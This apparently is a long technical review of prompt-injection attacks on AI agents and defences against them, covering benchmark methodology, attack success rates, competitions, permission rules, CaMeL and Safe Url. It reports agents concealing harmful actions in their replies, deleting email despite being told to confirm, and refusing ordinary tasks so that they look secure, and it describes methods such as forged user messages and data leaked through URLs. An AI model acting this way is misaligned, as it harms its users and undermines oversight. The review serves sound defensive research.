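AutoDojo also shows that a defense's measured success depends heavily on the choice of test tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the request leaves open. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some document said. When the agent is following a document, an injection can pass as an ordinary item on a to-do list, so the filter has little to detect. A test made up only of precise requests would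 therefore greatly overstate how well the filter works.

### A test procedure

A team that has trained an agent on injections can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Test on tasks that the agent did not train on, preferably from a different domain. Include vague requests as well as precise ones.
2. Use attack methods that supplied no training data, as Chen and colleagues did with SecPO.
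3. Tell the attacker how the defence works, and let it revise its injections after each attempt. Researchers use "adaptive" for either ability, so He and colleagues call an attacker with the knowledge "defence-adaptive" and one that revises "iterative-adaptive".
4. Set the number of attempts per case in advance and use the same number for every agent. Record the attempt on which each attack first succeeded.
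5. Have a person check a sample of the judge's decisions.
6. Measure benign utility and utility under attack for the same checkpoint, and put the undefended model through the whole test too.

It is easiest to judge whether an attack succeeded when ordinary code can inspect the result, as in AgentDojo, and harder in text tasks. The official check for SEP, the text benchmark used to test SecPO, looks for a word that should appear only if the model followed the injection. Chen and colleagues found that this check counted "cat" as present in "indicate". They instead asked three judge models three times each and counted a success only if all nine answers agreed. They also read 1,024 outputs themselves and found no errors under the nine-answer rule and 67 false successes under the official check.

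An attacker that trains on a score can also learn to exploit it. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker repeated a target phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Automatic checks also need some human supervision. In their competition for human attackers, people had to settle appeals when AgentDojo's automatic checks failed.

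That competition drew more than 500 participants. On the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the automated search, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one beat the search with 75% and the other two did worse. Automated search is therefore a reasonable substitute for a single skilled attacker, but a team with a high-risk product should also pay people to attack it.

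Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Chen and colleagues released a version of the genetic search that uses cheaper models and can make 800 attempts on each of the 80 AgentDojo cases for under $200, even if every attempt fails. A cheaper attacker model may miss attacks that a stronger one would find, so a team should use the same attacker before and after training.

### Frontier models in a public competition

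*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a security testing company. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered office and shopping tools, coding, and computer use through screenshots. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters, so the results measure the models alone.

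Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The results are less reassuring when counted by scenario, because participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are lower than they would be under the definition of compromise used in other tests, because in nearly all the scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed only 23.7% of its harmful actions, which implies that it took a harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its reported attack success rate.

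In other ways, the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed the agent to make. Most of the models also ran with reasoning turned off. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on, so this setting may matter somewhat.

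The replays also show which attacks are worth keeping for later tests. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test set built from attacks on weak models could therefore make a strong model look invulnerable. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they originally broke, so running each attack only once gives a noisy result.

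The competition's models date from 2025. Public figures for newer ones come from narrower tests:

- In OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, 0.21% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.
- On DTaP's static attacks, Chen and colleagues measured 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and cite 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models ran in different agent software, OpenClaw and Claude Code, which could explain some of the gap.
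- Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 was about as secure as their SecPO model on AgentDojo when the attacker had 800 attempts per case. They note that GPT-5.5 has several proprietary defences, so this may not describe the model alone.

Astra's 0.21% is the latest of these figures for a model without its safeguards, and it is very low. But it is a rate per attempt, and attackers can try more than once.

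### How repeated attempts add up

If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others, ASR@k (the success rate with up to *k* attempts per case) would be

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% after ten attempts, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% after a hundred, and more than 99.9% after 800. An agent that resists 99% of attempts would therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

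Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on later attempts, which makes the real risk higher than the formula predicts. The formula can overestimate the risk when some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the 1% average comes from 100 cases, and attacks always succeed in one of them and never in the other 99. The attacker then compromises 1% of cases however many attempts they make.

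The competition results show how large the second effect can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the formula predicts that they would break

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%

of the scenarios, or about 30. They broke 13. Successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios, although participants also chose where to spend their attempts, so the true number per scenario varied.

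Nasr and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their automated search, which usually stopped finding new successful attacks after 100 to 200 attempts. A single run of 800 attempts may therefore find fewer attacks than several fresh starts would. The researchers suspect that running more searches in parallel would have produced successful attacks in more of the GPT-5 Mini cases.

A team can't calculate ASR@100, the attack success rate when an attacker gets 100 attempts, from a single-attempt rate. It has to run the attempts and report the success rate at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 800 attempts. The low budgets represent an attacker who sends the same injection to thousands of strangers, and the high budgets represent one who targets a single company's agent.

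### How much a small test can show

Adaptive tests take a lot of resources to run, so most use few cases. SecPO's seven successes in 80 AgentDojo cases (8.8%) give a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The test can't distinguish between rates in that range with much confidence.

A result of zero needs the same treatment. He and colleagues tested PIPETTE's agents on 40 AgentDojo pairs, with adaptive ASRs between 0% and 10%. To find the highest true rate that is still compatible with no successes in 40 cases, solve

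(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.025

which gives *p* ≈ 8.8%. An agent with no failures in 40 cases could therefore still be as vulnerable as one with seven in 80, though this would take some luck.

Lowering the upper limit on the attack success rate to 1% takes about 370 test cases without a successful attack. With Chen and colleagues' cheaper search, that would cost at most about $925, which a company that deploys agents can afford. It is harder to write 370 cases that differ enough to count as separate evidence.

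Confidence intervals also account only for chance in which cases were drawn. They don't measure how the agent would do against a stronger attacker, and they apply to the agent's real work only if the cases resemble it, which PIPETTE's preselected pairs don't.

### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

Researchers have tested Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo several times, with very different results.

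| Test | Base model | Attack | Attempts per case | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Static | 1 | 2.2% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Static | 1 | 5% |
| *Learning to Inject* | Llama-3.3-70B | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Up to 260 | 21.88% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | Up to 800 | 78.8% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Genetic search | Up to 800 | 96% |

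A defence with an ASR of 30% would look worse than Meta-SecAlign when compared with the third row and much better when compared with the fifth, although both rows describe the same base model. The two rows differ in attackers, attempt budgets and test cases, and it isn't possible to say how much each contributes to the gap.

The base model matters too. Both genetic searches used the same 80 cases and budget, yet the results differ by 17 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also gave their agent a protection that repeats the user's request, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the attack succeeded in 99% of cases when Nasr and colleagues added the same protection to the Llama version.

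It is better to compare each defended model with the undefended model in the same test. Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 96% on Llama and from 81.3% to 78.8% on Qwen. By this measure, both papers show that it gave almost no protection against this attack. SecPO lowered the rate to 8.8% on the same Qwen model, and the comparison is fair because only the training changed.

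Results for filters vary just as widely. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 4.6% of the time in AutoDojo's test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.0% in its test on GPT-4o-mini and 71% in Nasr and colleagues' test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare defences, because they often followed each original paper's setup.

Results from competitions with human attackers are especially hard to compare. In one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, 9.3% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because some had found a good attack and kept reusing it, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

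Missing results can also mislead readers. Yin and colleagues excluded the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign from their AgentDojo tests because it completed too few agent tasks. This was sensible, but a reader who compares only the models in their table won't see that the training made this model worse at completing tasks.

### When refusals pass for security

Refusals lower the attack success rate, so an overcautious agent can look as secure as a more useful one. On AgentDyn, no static attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5.0 or GPT-5.5, but Opus 5.0 completed only 70.0% of ordinary tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The undefended Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, completed 71.7%, about the same as Opus 5.0.

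The gap between Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.5 is only eight tasks out of 60 and could partly be due to chance. The excessive refusals that Chen and colleagues saw in the runs are stronger evidence.

Filters can have a similar effect. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's benign utility from 74.2% to 39.2%, so the agent often failed at ordinary tasks that required the filtered content. ProtectAI's filter sometimes misclassified the secret that the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it. The theft then failed even if the filter hadn't detected the injection. Nasr and colleagues excluded those cases, but a team that relied on the raw ASR would have counted them as successful defences.

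A team can avoid rewarding this behaviour by using AgentDojo's version of utility under attack, which gives no credit for stopping or for completing both the user's task and the attacker's. The team should also record refusals separately and read some of them, because stopping is sometimes correct. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the only copy of the payment details is in a file that an attacker has altered, the agent should ask the user before it pays.

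## Limiting the tools, data and destinations an agent can reach

A persistent attacker can sometimes hijack even the most robust trained agents, so developers also limit what a hijacked agent can do. They can withhold tools, keep private data out of reach, block certain destinations or fix the agent's plan before it reads anything hostile. These limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack, but they often stop the agent from doing things its user wants.

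### Should developers rely on the model?

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, so developers should design agents so that successful manipulation does little damage. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers' lies will fool the worker, so the company also has software that caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position, and to build those.

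OpenAI still credits training with stopping most attacks. Most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to extract information from a conversation, and the model refuses in most known cases. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, although using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a more general argument. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the appropriateness of sharing information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it is and under what authority it moves. They apply the same test to an agent's actions:

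1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its context.
2. An agent often learns these facts from content that outsiders can write.
3. An attacker can assert a false fact that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
4. The agent can't verify every such claim.
5. An agent that acts on unverified claims will therefore carry out some attacks, and one that rejects them will block some legitimate work.

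In one example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. That claim is not an instruction, so a rule against following instructions in data doesn't determine whether the agent should pay.

The formal version considers two situations that look identical to the agent. The approval is real in one and forged in the other. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. Its two error rates are then

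*p* (paying the attacker) + (1 − *p*) (blocking the honest refund) = 1.

If the agent pays 10% of refund requests that look like this, it blocks 90% of the honest ones. Training cannot reduce both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals at once.

The theorem applies only where two such situations look the same to the agent. If software can look up the approval in the finance system, they no longer do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but this is not part of their proof. Their argument also counts against strict isolation, because an agent that ignores everything outsiders write will ignore real approvals too.

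They also tested how easily false context can mislead a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything, and another copy of the model wrote emails meant to make it send one. Unrevised emails succeeded in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. The success rate rose to 96.7% when the attacker ran three parallel searches with up to 15 rounds of revision each. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user.

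This result overstates the danger to a well-designed product. The assistant had standing instructions to send email directly when appropriate, without asking the user first, and any sent email counted as a successful attack, even a routine acknowledgement. Software could also have checked whether the user had written the quoted message. The test does show that a capable model can mistake a stranger's claim for its user's permission.

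Chen and colleagues reply that "a model alone can be very robust". Their SecPO model resisted most adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, as well as instructions hidden in images, although it was trained only on text. An adaptive attacker with 1,600 attempts never succeeded against it on any of three goals, but succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Peng and colleagues also say their results challenge the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure".

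Chen and colleagues add that sandboxes fail too, citing two escapes from OpenAI's Codex sandbox and a compiler bug in Wasmtime, which runs untrusted code in isolation. They conclude that real systems need robust models, detectors and sandboxes, and that none of these is perfect.

The two sides are mostly discussing different problems. Chen and colleagues exclude cases where the agent must work out from context what to trust, and they cite Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's work as an example. SecPO's results therefore don't show that training can handle a case like the refund email, which is itself not evidence that training fails against ordinary injections.

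Sandbox escapes weaken the claim that limits outside the model offer a guarantee. But developers can usually fix a faulty rule or bug exactly once they find it, whereas a successful injection may still work when reworded in many different ways. This is a good reason to put the strictest limits in software even when the model is robust.

### Separating hostile content from dangerous actions

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security, to decide where limits should go. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a developer can stop it by removing either one or by blocking the path between them:

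1. List everything the agent reads that an outsider could have written, including attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents.
2. List every action that could cause harm. Some are easy to miss, such as loading an image, which sends a request to somebody's server.
3. For each combination of source and sink, ask whether the user's task needs both.
4. If it doesn't, remove one of them for that task. If it does, narrow the action or require the user's approval.
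5. Grant the remaining permissions for this task only, and withdraw them when it ends.

For an inbox assistant that can also browse and run code, the list might include these paths:

| Path to block | Restriction | What the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger's email leads the agent to send out tax documents | Send only to addresses the user has saved | Forwarding files to new contacts |
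| An email leads the agent to load a link containing private data | Load only addresses that are already public | Automatic access to personal links |
| A web page leads the agent to buy something | Browse while logged out | Shopping through the user's account |
| An attachment leads the agent to run code that uploads files | Run code without network access | Downloading software during the task |

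An agent such as OpenAI's Atlas shares the context and data of the user's own browser. If the user is signed in to a bank, a hijacked agent can act as the bank's customer. Logged-out browsing puts the agent in a separate session without the user's logins, so websites treat it as an anonymous visitor. It can still compare prices or read the news, but it can't check the user's orders. Logging out doesn't protect private information the user has already put in the conversation.

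Per-task permissions narrow what the agent can do within an account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Software can withhold whole functions, such as sending email, and can also limit the details of an action, so that an agent paying a bill can pay only the named company and only the stated amount.

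Telling an agent about a limit is weaker than enforcing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that combined an authorised internal request with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, and still sent it in 12% after the user said that external communication needed approval. The same statement cut GPT-5.4's rate from 34% to zero and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to zero. A correctly written rule in the email software would have blocked the message for all three models.

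A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can use. When ChatGPT builds a small application, OpenAI runs it in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Limits on outbound connections are essential if the sandbox contains private data, because hostile code that can't damage the rest of the computer could still upload everything it finds inside. Because sandboxes sometimes fail, developers should keep passwords and unrelated files out of them.

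### Safe Url

A web address can contain data as well as identify a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to get an agent to load an address with private data in it, then read the data in the website's logs. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background when the agent loads an image or previews a link.

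OpenAI found two problems with using a list of trusted websites as a defence. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, and users can get into the habit of clicking through them.

OpenAI's Safe Url check looks at the exact address instead:

1. A web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, records addresses that it finds on the public web.
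2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that address in the crawler's records.
3. If it is there, the agent can load the page.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning with the full address.

An address that existed publicly before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it, so the check doesn't have to recognise private data. If an injection adds the user's tax number to a link, the new address won't match any record.

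Many legitimate links fail the same test. For example, a search for cars in London may need a web address that contains the user's location. The user would probably be happy to share this, but the link still reveals it to the site. OpenAI also asks for confirmation of every link to a website whose owner has asked for it not to be catalogued.

An attacker could still get a limited amount of information past this check by observing which public addresses an agent loads, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. The post suggests storing pages temporarily or stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. It also warns that an OpenAI developer who doesn't know about the check could build a new feature without it.

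### Meta's Rule of Two

A full source-sink analysis takes time, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a shortcut. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta says the rule is necessary until agents can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

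Meta's example, Email-Bot, breaks the rule because it reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox for context and sends replies for the user. The rule therefore forbids it from answering email unsupervised, though that is a large part of why someone would want it. The developer could limit it to trusted senders, cut off its access to older messages, or have it write drafts for the user to send. Drafts preserve most of the benefit, but the user has to read each one.

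The rule is easy to apply because it ignores degree. An agent counts as having private data whether it can see one calendar entry or ten years of email. The rule also leaves some risk. An agent that reads untrusted email and private files but can't send anything could still give its user a false summary. If the agent saves hostile text to its memory, a later session with different permissions may read it, so the software needs to keep treating saved text as untrusted.

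### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, lets an agent use tools while handling untrusted content, under tighter control. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that plans and acts never sees untrusted content.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

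1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and tags them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for an email address. It stores the answer as a value that keeps the untrusted tag.
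4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker has posted instructions in the channel to delete every message and send the user's files elsewhere. The privileged model never reads the post, and the program has no step that deletes messages or sends files. The post may mislead the quarantined model, but only into returning a wrong address.

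A wrong address would still send the message to the attacker, which the tags are meant to prevent. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents and information flow, includes a similar example in which an address extracted from an untrusted email remains untrusted. It proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted.

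The same policy also blocks Bob's real address, because it came from the same channel. The user's reasonable request would fail unless they typed the address, approved it or kept it in a trusted address book.

Tags also prevent leaks that separating the models would miss. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that uses a quarantined model to help write an email reply. The model can see the user's private notes, and an injection gets it to quote them. The plan then sends the reply as intended, so the attacker steals the notes without adding a tool call. With tags, any answer based on private notes is also tagged private, and a policy can stop the agent from sending it out.

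The tags have to account for the program's branches as well as its data. For example, a plan might send a colleague "yes" if a private note mentions a merger and "no" otherwise. The planner wrote both words, so neither carries a private tag, but the colleague still learns whether the note mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that tags that follow only data are not enough for some plans.

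CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, whereas CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL could analyse a security alert for a long time and then fail at the last step because the plan has no step for requesting approval. CaMeLoT would find the omission at the start and prompt the planner to add the step. However, CaMeLoT also rejects some safe plans because it treats loops in a simplified way.

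CaMeL provides strong protection and solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Most AgentDojo tasks suit CaMeL unusually well, so its loss may exceed seven percentage points on other tasks.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

An agent asked to pay a bill stored in a named file can plan to read the file and send the money before it sees the bill. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way.

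All 60 tasks in Li and colleagues' own benchmark require this. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checking out. The researchers tested four kinds of restriction on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, using a static attack.

| Restriction | Benign utility | ASR |
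| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that it blocks attacks, because an agent that can't do the user's task may also fail at the attacker's task.

The other designs fail for related reasons. Tool Filter chooses the agent's tools at the start based on the user's request, and it often removes one that the agent will need later. Progent updates permissions during the task, but it makes mistakes when there are many tools, and these add up until it has blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT makes a plan and then checks proposed departures from it, which keeps the agent more useful. Some of AgentDyn's developers also created DRIFT, so its lead needs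 independent confirmation.

These results are close to a worst case for restrictions, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require replanning and told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. In practice, a restricted agent could ask for permission when its plan no longer works. How much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness in real use depends mainly on how many tasks are like AgentDyn's, which neither benchmark measures.

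Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical approach, because Meta-SecAlign completed 55.0% of ordinary tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. But that rate is for a static attack, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded against the same model almost every time.

A planner can prepare for some of the situations an agent might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a complete plan in advance, with checks for what might appear and a branch for each possibility. This worked better than expected, and better prompts made more tasks predictable enough to plan. But vague requests require many more branches, which raises costs and lowers performance. Fixed plans therefore work well for routine tasks such as paying known bills but poorly for open-ended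 requests.

### Testing rules, approval and taint tracking

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026), Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar compared increasingly strict rules on the same 13 tasks. They built the tasks and 12 simulated tools, including ones that send email, run commands and change industrial settings. A separate program checked whether each completed action matched what the user had authorised.

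The loosest rule was a list of allowed tools. The second added a simple check of arguments such as recipients and file paths, and the third made that check harder to evade with disguised values. The strictest allowed only the actions the task required and stopped confidential data from leaving. The table shows how many of 33 harmful action variants each rule would allow, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was tested on 156 attacks under each rule.

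| Rule | Harmful variants allowed | ASR | Benign utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 86% | 99% |
| Allowed tools only | 27 | 67% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 21% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 22% | 95% |
| Permissions bound to the task | 1 | 8% | 99% |

Under the strictest rule, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 84% of cases, so almost all of the protection came from the software. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, attempted it in 64% of cases and succeeded in 1.3%. The rule also raised the smaller model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 50% to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised actions that the model attempted by mistake.

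Simple and hardened argument checks performed alike because these attacks were static and didn't disguise their arguments. In a simulation where the attacker could disguise them over 25 attempts, the attack success rate was 85% with simple checks and 31% with hardened ones. A developer who tests rules only with undisguised attacks could easily miss this difference.

The tasks favoured restrictions, since each needed only one to three planned actions. Aljumaily and colleagues also used the same definition of an authorised action in the strictest rule and in scoring the results, which partly explains that rule's low attack success rate. A real policy will have omissions, so they estimated the effect of missing rules by simulating a model that always obeys the attacker. On a harm scale of 0 to 10, average harm was 0.69 with a complete policy, 1.62 with 80% of the rules and 3.21 with 60%.

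Human approval and taint tracking were tested only in simulation. Taint tracking here means that software marks a session once the agent has read untrusted content. The simulated reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests at first, and fewer as requests accumulated. The next table again assumes a model that always obeys the attacker.

| Safeguards | Attacks with any unauthorised action | Average harm | Approval requests per ordinary task |
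| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-bound permissions | 23% | 0.69 | 0 |
| The same, with approval for severe actions | 23% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| The same, with approval for lesser actions too in tainted sessions | 9% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Approval and taint tracking without permission rules | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

Requiring approval for severe actions had no further effect because the permissions had already blocked them all. Taint tracking helped by sending the reviewer less severe actions that the permissions allowed, such as writing a report after reading an untrusted file. If taint tracking failed completely, harm rose back to 0.69 but no higher.

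Without permission rules, the compromised agent kept asking until the reviewer made a mistake. Automatically denying every request after the first in a session cut the share of attacks that included a severe action from 100% to 17.3%. These figures depend on an invented reviewer, so they are better evidence about how the safeguards interact than about how much protection real people would provide.

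### What a permitted tool can still do

In the tests on real models, all the attacks that got past the strictest rule came from one task. The user had asked for a report on a pressure reading, and the injection told the agent to falsify the report. If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, this task had 12, and Qwen2.5-7B falsified the report every time. More argument checks wouldn't have helped, because the user had authorised the report and the agent used the correct tool and file.

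The same problem arises whenever the harm is in what the agent writes. An agent with permission to email a customer can include a phishing link. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the user wanted a medical diagnosis and the attacker injected an instruction to give a plausible wrong one. Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong diagnosis, while the SecPO model gave the right one. No limit on tools would have blocked the wrong answer and allowed the right one, so in this case the user's safety depended on the model.

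CaMeL has this weakness too. An injection can get the quarantined model to write a false summary. The interpreter will correctly tag it as untrusted, but the program will still display it if the user asked for a summary. Safe Url stops an address from leaking data, but OpenAI warns that it doesn't establish whether a page's content is trustworthy.

Restrictions are also hard to apply when a legitimate action needs a detail from an untrusted source. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the account number is on the invoice. A rule that accepts only trusted account numbers blocks the payment, but if the rule accepts the number on the invoice, an attacker who has changed that number gets the money. For a regular supplier, the software can compare the number with earlier payments. For a new one, somebody has to confirm it with the supplier through a separate channel,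 such as a call to a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

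## Checking actions and content while the agent runs

Some actions are harmless in one case and disastrous in another, so no fixed rule can correctly allow or block them every time. An inbox agent that emails a new contact could be sending a quote to a customer or tax documents to a thief. Developers can ask the user to confirm each of these actions or have an action monitor decide whether to allow it. They can also use an input filter to try to catch attacks before they influence the agent's actions.

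### Which actions need approval

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to sharing permissions as critical actions that need the user's approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a more general rule that the agent should ask the user when its next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards. Under this rule, the inbox agent can read and summarise messages freely, but it has to ask before forwarding the tax documents because forwarding can't be undone and the user only wanted a summary.

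Asking users to confirm an agent's actions can save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmations at intermediate points in a long task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. This is probably because users can correct an error before the agent builds on it.

### Who decides to ask

Either the model or ordinary software can decide when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI trains its models to follow a written confirmation policy, and developers who use the models in their own products can change it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which software asks before the agent runs a command or modifies a file.

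OpenAI measures how often its models ask when they should. In 2025, ChatGPT agent asked before 91.0% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked before at least 99.9% of critical actions. OpenAI and, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's later system card give these rates for newer models using a computer:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
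| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The rates are high but haven't improved. They also say little about prompt injection, because the 2025 system card lists these tests under the risk that the agent makes a mistake, and the later cards don't mention injections in them. The probability that matters here is

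P(payment without approval) = P(hijack) × P(no request | hijack)

where the last term is the chance that a hijacked agent doesn't ask. Suppose an injection hijacks the agent in 1% of attempts, and the agent normally fails to ask before 2% of payments. If hijacking had no effect on asking, the attacker would get an unapproved payment in 0.02% of attempts, or one in 5,000. But the model that has accepted the attacker's instructions also decides whether to ask. If the injection convinces it that the user has already approved the payment, the rate is 1%, or one in 100.

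A model can fail to ask for confirmation even when there is no attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting her email anyway. OpenAI reports that in its simulated workplace tasks, the confirmation policy greatly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions but had a smaller effect on data leaks, which fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. A purchase is probably easier to recognise as needing approval than a message that contains one confidential detail.

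Text in an email can't get an agent past a confirmation step that software enforces. This works well when a tool has one obvious effect, such as sending an email or making a payment, but it is harder to apply to a browser, where a click might open a menu or buy a car. Even for named tools, the software needs a way to identify the dangerous ones. Yan had a language model sort tools by consequence from their descriptions. In a simulation, a rule that should have blocked a whole category missed 14% of the tools in it.

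For browser agents, the software can require user supervision based on which website is open. ChatGPT agent launched with a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This doesn't depend on the model's judgement of each click, but the user has to keep watching. A reasonable compromise is to have software enforce confirmation for payments, outgoing messages and deletions wherever these are separate tools, and let the model decide when to ask for confirmation of other actions.

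### What the user needs to see

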